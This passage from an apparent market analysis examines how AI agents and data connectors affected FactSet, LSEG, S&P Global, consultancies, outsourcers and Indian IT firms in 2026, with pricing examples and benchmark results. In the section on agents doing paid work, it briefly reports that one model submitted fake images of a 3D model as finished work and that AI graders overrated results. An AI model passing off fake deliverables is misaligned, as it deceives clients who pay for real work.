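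The vendor could charge per request instead. If the bank's agents make 10 million requests a year, 24 cents each would bring in the $2.4 million. But the bank would then have a reason to store and reuse answers, so the vendor would want a minimum payment.

FactSet has moved in this direction. MarketBeat's *FactSet Research Systems Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* reported Viswanathan as saying in March that direct exposure to per-user pricing was under 20% of annual subscription value. The rest had minimum payments or was part of enterprise agreements, which cover a whole client firm. If every client cut its licences by a fifth, FactSet would immediately lose at most a fifth of 20%, or 4% of subscription value. That is $98 million of the $2.45 billion it had then, or about seven months of growth at its 2026 pace.

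That calculation understates the risk over a longer period, because a bank with a fifth fewer analysts will ask for a cheaper enterprise agreement when the old one ends. In the quarter to February, most of the subscription value up for renewal went into enterprise agreements or contracts of more than three years, and the average renewal was over 30% longer than before. As with law firms' subscriptions, long contracts protect revenue but also delay any sign that customers want less.

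Early figures showed little sign of a fall in users. FactSet had 241,352 users at the end of February, up 10% in a year. The increase over the last three months was only 1,489, or 0.6%, according to FactSet (2026). Growth may have been slowing, though one quarter is weak evidence. On the March call, an analyst asked what would happen if all the workstation business turned into data sold by usage. Goran Skoko, the chief revenue officer, expected usage fees on top of enterprise agreements to "more than compensate" for any lost workstation revenue.

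### Data connections to Claude and its rivals

Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI models to outside data and tools. An analyst at a bank might ask Claude to compare the profit margins of five retailers. Claude sends a request to the data vendor's MCP server, which checks that the bank has paid for those figures and returns them. Claude then writes the comparison. The bank pays Anthropic for the model and the vendor for the data, and the analyst may never open the vendor's workstation.

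The connectors and plugins that data firms contributed to Anthropic's finance release of 24 February used this arrangement. FactSet was working with OpenAI and other AI developers as well as Anthropic, and with the data-storage companies Snowflake and Databricks, so that clients could combine its figures with their own.

Customers took up the connections quickly. FactSet launched its MCP server in December 2025, and the server had over 120 active clients by the end of March. Hupp's *FactSet Research Systems Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reported that more than 650 clients had contracts or trials by the end of August. According to LSEG's *Q3 2026 Trading Update* (2026), over two-thirds of its 50 largest customers had an MCP connection by the autumn.

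AI products have brought in little revenue so far. FactSet's requests for data through its interfaces grew sevenfold from one quarter to the next, but AI products accounted for only a little over 10% of the $86 million of subscription value it added in the quarter to August, or around $9 million. That is 0.3% of its total subscription value. LSEG expected AI to make "a growing contribution to revenues over time", which suggests the contribution was still modest.

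FactSet has some evidence that the connections help it sell. Most workstation customers that added MCP later spent more with the company overall, and clients using its AI products increased their subscriptions twice as fast as other clients in the last quarter. These comparisons probably overstate the products' effect, because a growing bank with a large technology budget is more likely to try a new connection and would have bought more data anyway. Still, they are evidence against the simplest fear, that a client will connect Claude and cancel the workstation.

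The connection could make the vendor easier to replace. A bank that stops using a vendor's workstation has to retrain its analysts and rebuild their spreadsheets. If those analysts work in Claude, the bank may only have to connect Claude to another supplier, and the analysts might hardly notice. Even if the vendor keeps the contract, it could lose bargaining power at the next renewal.

How much a data provider loses depends on what it sells. Annual accounts are public, and several companies sell cleaned-up versions, so a rival source is not hard to find. Customers have less choice when they need a live exchange price or an index licence. Viswanathan said FactSet was protected by work such as calculating value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in bad markets. The calculation can use millions of data points and tens of thousands of simulations, and a single wrong input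 can distort the result without anyone noticing. FactSet also stores more than 2.5 million research notes written by fund managers' analysts, which makes it harder for those customers to leave. Viswanathan is a chief executive defending his company, but he does identify work that a plugin cannot easily take over.

Anthropic is a competitor as well as a distributor. On 5 May it released ten AI agents for finance, including one that drafts pitch decks, the presentations bankers use to win clients. FactSet sells Pitch Creator for the same job. FactSet's shares fell as much as 8.1% after the announcement, and Morningstar's fell more than 3%, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026).

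For now, the connections look mainly like a sales channel. The vendors keep their contracts with the banks, and LSEG's plugin works only with an LSEG subscription. FactSet has the most to lose if analysts stop caring which program they use, because much of its value lies in its software and in data that others can also assemble.

### Results and pressure from shareholders

LSEG, FactSet and S&P Global all grew about as fast as they had before the selling, or faster.

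| Company | Period in 2026 | Organic growth, whole company | Organic growth, a more exposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSEG | July to September | 8.8% | 5.2%, Data & Analytics |
| FactSet | year to August | 7%, subscription value | 5%, institutional investors (last quarter) |
| S&P Global | July to September | 7% | 5.5% to 7% expected for the year, Market Intelligence |

LSEG's trading and clearing businesses, which grew 12.5% in unsettled markets, contributed a lot to its total. Data & Analytics, a better test of the February fear, grew more slowly than any other division. But LSEG's subscription businesses together grew 6.6% and their growth was accelerating, which is hard to reconcile with customers leaving for Claude. The company raised its forecast for the year to at least 8% and expected its strongest growth since 2018.

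LSEG also planned to spend about $3.5 billion on Octus, a supplier of private-credit data, and $1.75 billion on Trumid, a bond-trading business. Private-credit data are harder to gather from public documents than company accounts are, so Octus would give LSEG more data that AI developers cannot easily copy.

By 11 February the activist investor Elliott Management had reportedly built a stake in LSEG and begun talks with it. Activists buy shares in a company to press its managers for changes. With its annual results soon afterwards, LSEG announced a £3 billion share buyback, up from £2.1 billion in 2025, and a better forecast than analysts expected. The shares rose, as interactive investor's *London Stock Exchange bounces on share buyback boost* reported. Elliott may have influenced the size of the buyback, but LSEG had been buying back shares before Elliott's stake became public.

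FactSet's subscription growth rose from 6.7% in February to 7.1% in May, according to FactSet (2026), and was 7% for the year to August. But the adjusted operating margin fell by about 1.8 percentage points to 34.5%, partly because of spending on infrastructure and security and partly because of larger staff bonuses. The company expects subscription growth of 5% to 6.5% for the year to August 2027, a forecast it repeated on 10 November, according to dpa-AFX's *FactSet Reaffirms FY27 Outlook* (2026). The expected slowdown could reflect ordinary caution in forecasting, but it is also consistent with a mild version of the harm that investors feared from AI.

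*S&P Global (SPGI) Q3 2026 Earnings* (Pham, 2026) reported that S&P Global's revenue from indices grew 20%, while ratings revenue grew only 2%, down from 17% in the previous quarter. AI was not taking business from the rating analysts and, if anything, was bringing them more, because the largest cloud companies had sold about $240 billion of bonds in nine months while building data centres. *S&P Global Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026) attributed the slow growth in ratings revenue partly to borrowers shifting from riskier debt to investment-grade bonds, which widened the gap between growth in bond sales and growth in fees.

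S&P's more telling news concerned Capital IQ, its company-research database and software, which is the part of the group most like FactSet. Traders Magazine's *S&P Global Evolves Market Intelligence Operating Model to Accelerate Agentic Solutions* (2026) reports that in July S&P reorganised the surrounding division to bring its data, software and AI products closer together. On 27 October it put Capital IQ and related data businesses under review and said it might separate them from the company. Chief executive Martina Cheung wanted to invest "where we are strongest", in credit, equities and commodities. If it does separate them, S&P would keep its ratings and benchmarks and part with a business that is easier to imitate, though this is far from an admission that AI is hurting Capital IQ.

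S&P's shares fell 4.2% to $450 during trading that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P Global Drops 4.2% Despite Earnings Beat as Spin Review Spooks Investors* (2026). FactSet's shares were at $266 in early October, according to InTickers' *FactSet Research Systems Inc. (FDS) Stock Analysis*. FactSet bought back shares at an average of about $250 in the quarter that included the February falls, so eight months of good results had not raised the price much.

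Investors valued S&P Global much more highly than FactSet relative to earnings. FactSet traded at about 15 times the $18.01 a share it earned in its last financial year, on its own adjusted measure, while S&P traded at about 25 times the adjusted earnings of $17.70 to $17.95 a share it expected for 2026. Both had recently grown 7%, so the gap must come mostly from what investors expected later, including how much of each business they thought AI could replace.

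## Consultancies and business-process outsourcers

Consultancies and outsourcers mostly sell the time of trained people, so an AI agent that saves a client working hours could cut their revenue directly. They have no equivalent of Westlaw or a stock index to license. Investors sold shares in several of them on 3 February 2026, along with shares in the publishers and data companies. They sold Accenture shares again on 23 February, when Anthropic promoted Claude Code as a way to replace COBOL systems.

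### Advice, installation and routine office work

Consultancies such as Accenture, Capgemini and Cognizant advise companies, install their computer systems and often maintain those systems for years. A manufacturer might hire one to replace its enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which records orders, stock and accounts. The German company SAP is a leading supplier of this software. The consultants ask staff how they work, set up the new system to suit them, rewrite the manufacturer's own additions to the old system, transfer years of records, test everything and train the users.

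An agent could do much of this work, such as reading the old code, matching fields between the two databases, writing the conversion programs and drafting the tests. It would be less useful for settling a dispute between two factories that count stock differently, and a person would still have to take responsibility for switching off the old system.

*Tech stocks go into free fall* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-software company Palantir, was promoting its AI product when he told investors that it could cut complex SAP migrations from "years of work" to "as little as two weeks". Analysts at the broker Jefferies were more modest. Their own checks suggested that AI was clearly shortening migrations, and they expected it to slow IT companies' revenue growth for one to two years.

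The risk to advisory work is harder to assess. An AI agent can collect market figures, compare a company with its competitors and draft the slides, but clients also pay for what consultants have learned at other companies, and sometimes for an outsider's support for a decision that managers have already made.

Business-process outsourcers such as Genpact and Teleperformance run clients' routine office work under contract. For an insurer, their staff might read a claim, check that the policy covers it, ask for missing papers, calculate the payment and refer suspicious cases to an investigator. In payroll they match timesheets to contracts and fix any mismatches, and in customer support they reset passwords and arrange refunds. Most of this work arrives on a computer and follows written rules, much like the contract review in Anthropic's legal plugin. An AI agent could handle the straightforward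 cases and leave disputed claims and angry callers to people.

The effect on revenue depends on how the outsourcer charges. Suppose 500 of its workers process 100,000 claims a month for one insurer, and AI agents then take over 40% of the work.

| Pricing | Monthly bill before | Monthly bill after | Who gains at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 per worker | $1.25 million | $750,000 | the insurer |
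| $12.50 per claim | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | the outsourcer |

If the outsourcer charges per claim, it keeps what it saves on the wages of 200 workers, less the cost of the agents. But the insurer will ask for a share of that saving when the contract is renewed. The insurer could also run the agents itself and outsource only the difficult claims. Charging per transaction therefore protects an outsourcer for about as long as its contracts last.

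### The falls of 3 and 23 February

Kashyap and Dikshit report in *US STOCKS-S&P 500, Nasdaq drop as selloff in software, cloud firms accelerates* that Accenture had fallen 8.6% by early afternoon on 3 February. Capgemini closed 9.2% lower in Paris, according to Lee and Salve (2026) in *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption*. The Mainstream's *Anthropic’s AI automation push raises fresh concerns for India’s IT services sector* (2026) reports that Cognizant fell close to 9%. None of the three companies had published results that day.

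| Company | Date | Fall | News from the company itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | 3 February | 8.6%, during trading | none |
| Capgemini | 3 February | 9.2% | none |
| Cognizant | 3 February | close to 9% | none |
| Genpact | 3 February | 7.5% | none |
| Gartner | 3 February | more than 22% | weak forecast for 2026 |
| Accenture | 23 February | 6.6% | none |

Shares in Gartner, which sells research and advice on technology, fell the most, by 22%, and the obvious reason was its forecast for 2026. Mishra (2026) reported in *Gartner forecasts downbeat annual results on slowing demand at consulting unit* that, before trading began, the company forecast revenue of $6.46 billion, when analysts had expected $6.71 billion. It forecast adjusted earnings of $12.30 a share, 9% below the analysts' average of $13.53. If investors had kept the same price-earnings multiple, the shares should have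 fallen by about 9%, so the 22% fall means that they also cut the multiple by about 14%.

AI may have contributed to the weak forecast too. Mishra cited tighter budgets and customers who used automation and their own AI tools to do more planning themselves. Consulting revenue fell 13% in the last quarter of 2025, but consulting brought in only about 8% of Gartner's revenue. Subscriptions matter more, and Gartner (2026) reported that its contract value grew just 1% in a year, excluding exchange-rate effects.

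Gartner's forecast also makes that day's other falls harder to interpret. Barchart's *Why are Genpact (G) shares soaring today* attributed Genpact's 7.5% drop to Gartner's results, which seemed to confirm fears about IT services and consulting in general. Genpact processes other companies' paperwork and has little in common with a research firm, so fear of Anthropic's plugins would explain the drop at least as well. On 5 February Genpact (2026) forecast first-quarter revenue growth of 5.5% to 6.5%, and its shares rose sharply the next day.

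The cause of the second Accenture fall is clearer. Trefis' *Accenture Stock (-6.6%)* (2026) found no news about the company and attributed the drop to Anthropic's COBOL announcement, which also lowered IBM's shares. Modernising old systems is profitable work for consultancies. Accenture's shares fell to their lowest price in a year.

Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre operator, had been losing value for nearly a year when it published its annual results on 26 February. The shares then rose, according to Seeking Alpha's *Teleperformance*, an analysis by an investor who owned some. The company also replaced its three most senior executives when it published the results. Bloomberg's *Teleperformance Replaces CEOs With McKinsey AI Consultant* (2026) reported that the new chief executive was Jorge Amar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey whom Teleperformance had hired to help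 it deal with AI.

### Can agents do paid professional work?

The case for selling these shares depended on agents being able to do work that clients now pay people to do. Two tests have measured this ability on real jobs.

The first, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the hiring site Upwork, including 3D models, building designs, animations, audio, data analysis and web applications. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human reviewers compare this with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects that pass. The median project took the freelancer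 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $600.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, gives later scores. Claude Opus 4.6 working through Cowork reached 4.17%, or ten projects. That model came out on 5 February, so its score is a good measure of what Anthropic could offer when the shares fell. By July Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

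The agents available in early February could not do 95% of this work. Agents have since improved rapidly, at least on this test, as some investors who sold had expected.

Part of the gain to July came from the way the testers ran the models. A second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending them back for correction until it accepted the work or the spending limit was reached. The limit for Fable 5 was $150 a project, a quarter of the average price, against $50 for the other models. The length of a project was also a poor guide to whether an agent could do it, so long projects may not protect a consultancy.

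The index is only indirect evidence about Accenture or Genpact. Its projects lean heavily towards design and media, and the fields listed above don't include insurance claims or ERP. The client has also worked out and written down what it wants before the project starts, which is part of what people pay consultants to do. Processing a claim is probably easier than most of these projects, and replacing a manufacturer's ERP system is much harder.

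A client that hands its work to agents also needs people who can judge the results, and may prefer to pay an outsourcer for them. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI graders instead of people, the AI graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and the only way to notice was to open the model itself.

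The research group Epoch AI built the second test from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant background and use the same sort of tools as an employee. Epoch grades the results by hand against a list of requirements, at the standard it expects of its staff. The project grew out of an earlier experiment in February, when Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task he tried, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

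*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the marks and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, the same weakness in judging that the AI graders showed on the freelance projects.

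The two results are compatible, because Epoch requires more than a finished product that a client would accept. Its pass mark is also a poor measure of the danger to consultancies. For example, if a consultant would take 100 hours to write a report but needs only 45 to check and finish an agent's failing draft, a client who pays by the hour saves 55%. The saving would be smaller if the missing 18% of the marks were for the hardest part of the job, as Epoch's description of the research tasks suggests.

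### Who gets paid to install the agents

Some people in the industry argued that better AI would bring consultancies more work. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at Cognizant and so an interested party, said fears for large IT companies were "overblown" because clients still needed help to deploy the technology and use it widely (Reuters' *Threat to large IT firms 'overblown', Cognizant's AI chief says*). An insurer that wants agents to process claims has to do work that a Claude subscription doesn't include, such as connecting the agents to its old systems, deciding which records they may open, testing them on past claims and showing its regulator that it can explain their decisions.

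Anthropic announced a partnership with the Indian company Infosys on 17 February, two weeks after the selling. Business Recorder's *Infosys ties up with Anthropic, days after IT selloff* (2026) cited the large gap between a model that works in a demonstration and one that works in a regulated industry as a reason for the partnership. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, agreed that month to build Claude and Cowork into its clients' work, according to Horses for Sources' *How Anthropic is devouring IT services*. Cognizant had made Claude available to 350,000 employees and was developing products with it for banks and other financial companies.

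In March, Accenture expected its work with newer AI and data partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, to more than double over the coming year, but it forecast total revenue growth of only 3% to 5% (Bloomberg, *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling*, 2026). If this work had made up 5% of revenue, doubling it would have raised total revenue by 5%, the top of the forecast range. The work was therefore either still a small part of Accenture's business or partly replacing other work.

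In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a venture to sell services to companies. Clients evidently needed help, as Hodjat had argued, but the consultancies could no longer assume that clients would come to them for it.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, gives a reason for AI companies to move into services, which is that customers use more AI only as they build it into their systems and reorganise their work around it. AI companies increasingly pay for part of that effort. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 "forward-deployed engineers" by the end of 2027; these engineers build systems with customers. OpenAI has taken a stake in Thrive Holdings, whose businesses include accounting and IT services firms.

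The AI companies also need a great deal of revenue. Peterson calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required yearly revenue of about $1.47 trillion within ten years, assuming that investors want a 15% return and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash flow. With a 10% return and a 40% cash margin, the figure drops to $386 billion. Even that is about eight times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time, $47 billion, so the company has an incentive to look for income beyond subscriptions and usage fees.

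An AI company can install agents cheaply or at a loss because it earns money from the model for as long as the client uses it, whereas a consultancy has to make its profit on the installation. The consultancies' main protection is their size, since 10,000 engineers amount to less than 3% of Cognizant's workforce alone. AI companies will probably need partners for most clients over the next few years, but they could keep the largest and best-paid projects for themselves.

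### Results and forecasts in 2026

Accenture's results don't strongly support either side. In the quarter to February, its revenue grew 4% excluding exchange-rate effects, to $18 billion, more than analysts expected. In the quarter to May, growth slowed to 3%. Revenue of $18.72 billion was slightly below analysts' average forecast, while earnings per share rose 9% and beat forecasts, according to *IT services stocks fall after Accenture cuts guidance, Capgemini drops 8%* (2026).

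Accenture lowered the top of its growth forecast for the year to August from 5% to 4%, and on 18 June its shares fell 18% to $127.98, more than twice their fall on 3 February. HFS Research calculated in *Accenture slide puts AI consulting trade in focus* (2026) that the shares had lost about a quarter of their value in less than a week. Capgemini's shares fell about 9% and Cognizant's fell 10.3%.

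The war in Iran explains much of the slowdown. Reuters' *IT consulting firms fall after Iran war hits Accenture forecast* reported Accenture's statement that the conflict had cost its Middle East business $400 million in the quarter and would cost more in the next. If all of that was lost revenue, growth would otherwise have been about 5%, slightly faster than in the winter. That growth would be hard to explain if clients were abandoning consultants for Claude. But $400 million is about 2% of a quarter's revenue, which doesn't easily explain the size of the share fall. Investors who already doubted Accenture's future may have taken the weak forecast as confirmation.

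Accenture also signed $19.32 billion of new work in the quarter to May, 3% more than it billed. Bookings are a useful early sign because clients sign contracts before work begins. But they measure only the price of the work, so a company could report the same total while selling more projects at lower prices or needing fewer people to complete them.

Among the other companies, Gartner and Teleperformance expected little or no growth, and Concentrix, which also runs call centres, lowered its forecast.

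| Company | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accenture | growth of 3% to 4% in the year to August, lowered from 3% to 5% |
| Genpact | growth of 4.4% to 5.4% in the first quarter, without exchange-rate effects |
| Gartner | revenue of $6.46 billion, about the same as in 2025 |
| Teleperformance | growth of 0% to 2% |
| Concentrix | revenue of $9.93 billion to $10.03 billion, lowered from $10.04 billion to $10.18 billion |

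Genpact expected its division that sells AI, data and other technology to grow by at least a high-teens percentage. That implies slower growth in its traditional outsourcing business than in the company as a whole, though Genpact still expected that business to grow. It also forecast a rise of about 10% in adjusted earnings per share for the year. So far, Genpact seems able to sell the new technology faster than it loses the old work.

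Teleperformance, now called TP, had less to offset any weakness in its traditional business. Its main division grew 2.7% like for like in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Results* (2026), and the 2026 target for the whole group is lower. In its first-quarter report, TP (2026) said it had kept "strict commercial discipline" to protect its profits, which suggests that it turned down some work it considered underpriced. The new management sought more than €100 million a year in savings, partly by using AI.

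Concentrix, an American rival of Teleperformance, cut the midpoint of its revenue forecast by only 1.3%, but its shares fell heavily and pulled Teleperformance's down too. The Next Web's *Call-centre stocks slide as investors worry AI makes them uninvestable* described the cut as the first hard numbers behind a two-year-old fear about the sector. A cut of that size could easily come from a few clients having less business, or from clients moving calls to cheaper countries. Still, answering routine calls is among the easiest of these companies' services to hand to an AI agent, and Teleperformance, the largest company in that business, expected to grow by 2% at most.

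## Indian IT services: the February falls and the billing model behind them

India's large IT services companies build, maintain and run software and computer systems for companies mostly in the United States and Europe. They compete with Accenture and Capgemini for much of this work, but most of their engineers are in India, where wages are lower. Their shares fell a day later than those of American and European companies because Indian trading on 3 February ended before New York opened.

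### The falls from 4 to 24 February

Infosys and Wipro shares traded in New York fell 5.6% and 4.8% on 3 February, according to Mudgill (2026), in *Anthropic AI tool*. The next day the Nifty IT index, which covers ten large Indian IT companies, closed 5.87% lower at 36,345.65. This was its largest one-day fall since 23 March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. Capital Market's *Quick Wrap* (2026) gives falls of 7.26% for Infosys and 7.01% for TCS (Tata Consultancy Services), the largest company in the industry. Reuters' *Anthropic’s AI plug-ins shake India’s staffing-intensive IT sector; stocks dive 6%* (Kumar M and Tandon, 2026) gives a fall of 6.3% for the index from earlier in the session, when all ten companies were down.

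Investors were selling IT companies in particular, while Indian shares in general were doing well. The Nifty 50, the main index of large companies, rose 0.19% on 4 February. India and the United States had just agreed a trade deal that cut American tariffs from 50% to 18%, and Indian shares gained 4% on the day of the announcement, according to State Street's *India IT adapts to the AI shift* (2026).

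Anthropic's plugins were one reason for the fall, but the Indian broker Motilal Oswal thought the main one was Palantir's results call, where the company promised much faster SAP migrations (Nahar 2026, *9-12% of IT services revenue stands to be eliminated*). This makes sense, because Indian IT companies earn far more from installing and maintaining business software than from work like contract review.

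Hexaware, a smaller company, fell as much as 10% on 5 February after weak results. On Friday 6 February, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, all ten companies in the index fell again and the index lost 1.5%. Rediff's *Worst Week In 4 Months* (2026) reported a 6.4% fall for the week, with Infosys down 8.2% and Tech Mahindra 7.1%. HDFC Mutual Fund's *AI and Indian IT* (2026) gives 6.5% for a version of the index that includes dividends. Wednesday's and Friday's losses come to 7.3%, so the index must have gained about 1% on the other days.

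On Thursday 12 February the index fell more than 4% to a four-month low, bringing its loss since the selling began to 13%. TCS had dropped from India's fourth most valuable listed company to its sixth. Infinity Compliance's *Nifty IT slides to four-month low* (2026) gives a second cause for that day's fall. American employers had added more jobs than expected in January, so investors thought an early interest-rate cut was less likely. A cut might have encouraged American companies to spend more on IT.

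The effect of Anthropic's COBOL post of 23 February is harder to isolate. IBM's shares fell in New York that day after Indian trading had closed, so Indian investors could first respond on 24 February. The broker Jefferies had meanwhile downgraded six Indian IT companies, including TCS, Infosys and HCLTech. Business Today's *Jefferies cuts targets for Indian IT stocks by up to 33%* (2026) reports that Infosys fell 2.1% and TCS 0.8% after the downgrade. By 24 February Nifty IT was down more than 15% for the year, compared with 11.4% on 12 February, a further fall of at least 4%. Free Press Journal's *Indian IT nears AI-led revival* lists COBOL tools alongside Cowork among the month's fears. The COBOL tools were arguably the more direct threat, since State Street counts modernising old systems among the industry's main strengths.

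### Two trillion rupees or 1.5 trillion?

Kotak Neo's *Indian IT Stocks Slide Up to 8% as AI Fears Rattle Markets* (2026) estimated that IT companies lost about 2 lakh crore rupees (2 trillion rupees, or about $22 billion) of market value on 4 February. The estimate appeared with early falls of up to 8%, but it still looks reasonable for the end of the day. At the prices Mudgill reported that afternoon, five of the index's ten members (TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) had alone lost nearly 1.7 trillion rupees.

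Rediff puts the whole week's loss at only 1.51 trillion rupees, although the index fell slightly further over the week than on the Wednesday. The two totals may cover different companies, and TCS could also explain part of the gap. The index counts only shares that trade freely, and the Tata group holds most of TCS, so a gain in TCS on the other days would have reduced the total loss more than it lifted the index.

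Sinha (2026), in *Indian IT’s AI Reckoning Is Painful but Not Terminal*, gave a much larger loss of over 9 trillion rupees, but for a 25% fall over several months. Much of that fall came before the plugins.

### Revenue that grows with headcount

Kumar M and Tandon put the size of India's IT sector at $283 billion. *India Tech's Next Innings*, by the consultancy BCG, gives $300 billion and about 5.8 million employees, or roughly $52,000 of revenue per employee. *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), by the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, puts the sector at $265 billion and nearly 7% of GDP.

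The Indian IT services business began with a difference in wages. An American bank that needs 500 programmers can hire them at home or pay an Indian company less to do the work. The Indian company still makes a good profit because it pays Indian salaries. Around the turn of the century this model took business from IBM, EDS and hundreds of small American and European firms, according to *Existential threat, Value Trap or Temporary blip?* (Pai and Notaria, 2026), a note for the Indian broker BOB Capital Markets. Accenture and Capgemini did better because they moved much of their own work offshore.

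Profit also depends on the mix of staff. A typical project has a few experienced engineers who design the system and deal with the client, and many recent graduates who write routine code, run tests and fix faults. Graduates earn little compared with what the client pays for their time. As they gain experience they get promoted and cost more, so the company needs new projects for the next year's graduates. If it stops growing, it hires fewer graduates and its workforce becomes more expensive.

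AI agents are best at some of the work these graduates do. Ambrish Shah, an analyst at the broker Systematix, told Kumar M and Tandon that Claude could reduce clients' need for large vendor teams, and that AI threatened entry-level jobs by taking over routine development and testing. If the graduates' work disappears first, the company is left with its most expensive hours of labour.

For three decades, rising headcount at a large Indian IT company signalled that revenue would soon rise too, according to *Has AI broken the Indian IT model?* by the Indian stockbroker Zerodha. That link had already weakened by the year to March 2026. HCLTech, for example, had grown 4% to 5% over the previous couple of years without adding staff.

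Growth had also slowed sharply before anyone had heard of Cowork. Pai and Notaria give these figures for revenue in dollars.

| Company | Year to March 2022 | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 15.9% | 3.8% | −0.7% |
| Infosys | 20.3% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| HCLTech | 12.8% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Wipro | 27.3% | −2.4% | −0.3% |

The boom of 2021 and 2022 left the companies with high wage bills. State Street calculated that the sector's operating margin had fallen to 15.7% by December 2025, against a long-term average of 19.5%. The sector's shares cost about 19 times expected earnings, a fifth below their usual multiple. G Chokkalingam, who founded the research firm Equinomics, told Rediff that the February fall would have been milder if the industry had been growing at 10% or more. He called the selling an overreaction, but he thought the sector's years of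 creating wealth for shareholders were over.

### What happens to a contract when AI removes 30% of the hours

Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the hours worked, so it pays more if a job overruns and less if the job finishes early. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum for a result, such as a finished payments system or a year of maintenance. The IT company then bears the cost of delays but keeps any saving until the contract ends.

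In a hypothetical one-year contract, an IT company supplies 1.8 million hours of work, enough for about 1,000 engineers. It charges $30 an hour and labour costs it $20 an hour, so its revenue is $54 million, its costs are $36 million and its profit is $18 million. If AI removes 30% of the hours and the AI tools cost $2 million, labour costs fall to $25.2 million and total costs to $27.2 million.

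| What the client pays | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $54 million | $36 million | $18 million | 33% |
| Only the hours worked | $37.8 million | $27.2 million | $10.6 million | 28% |
| A new price that gives it two thirds of the saving | $43.2 million | $27.2 million | $16 million | 37% |
| The old price until renewal | $54 million | $27.2 million | $26.8 million | 50% |

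In the third case, the job needs 540,000 fewer hours, a saving of $16.2 million at the billed price. The client takes $10.8 million of this. If the client takes more than about 54% of the saving, the IT company earns less profit than it did before AI.

The same technology can therefore raise profit by almost half or cut it by two fifths. An IT company with fixed-price contracts has a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, while one that bills by the hour has little reason to unless it fears that a rival will undercut it.

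A client might use what it saves to order more software. Under the hourly contract, it would have to order 43% more work to bring the company's revenue back to $54 million. It would have to order about 70% more to bring profit back to $18 million, because the company now also pays for AI tools.

The example also assumes that the lost hours cost the company the same as the others. If they were all graduates' hours, at $14 each, the company would save less on wages, and its profit on the hourly contract would be about $7.4 million instead of $10.6 million. This assumes the client had been paying the same hourly rate for everyone.

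Companies had begun to change their contracts before February. KPMG's *The Indian ITBPM sector* (2025) noted a move towards fixed-price, subscription and usage-based deals. State Street expected more contracts to base payment on measurable business results, such as a lower cost of processing an insurance claim. Revenue would then no longer depend on hours worked, but clients would still compare the price with what another supplier would charge, or what the work would cost if their own staff did it with AI.

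A fixed price protects revenue only until renewal, as with outsourcers that charge per claim. Sharekhan's *Sector Update* (2026), a broker's note of 25 March, explains that when a client renews a contract for running its systems, the price of all the existing work falls at once, while new AI projects take six to eight quarters to bring in revenue. Revenue could therefore fall for a year or two, even if the new work eventually makes up the loss. Pai and Notaria were also watching for clients trying to renegotiate contracts of five, seven or ten years well before they ended.

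The effect should appear sooner in hourly contracts. In August the broker Kotak Institutional Equities reported that AI was reducing the work billed under such contracts, according to *AI Deflation, Weak Demand to Keep IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026).

### How much more do programmers produce with AI?

Two studies published after the February selling support the 30% in the example. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program) each engineer completed a month. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

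The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers who were active in a given month submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also got larger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat.

AI may not have caused all of this. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and with colleagues' output in the same month. Their main estimate was a gain of 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers thought these methods understated an effect that grows as people use AI more. Developers also chose how much to use the tools, so the most productive ones may have used them most.

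If a programmer produces 46% more in an hour, the same work takes 32% fewer hours, close to the 30% in the example. But a pull request is only one step in making software, and the conversion also assumes that checking and testing speed up as much as writing code.

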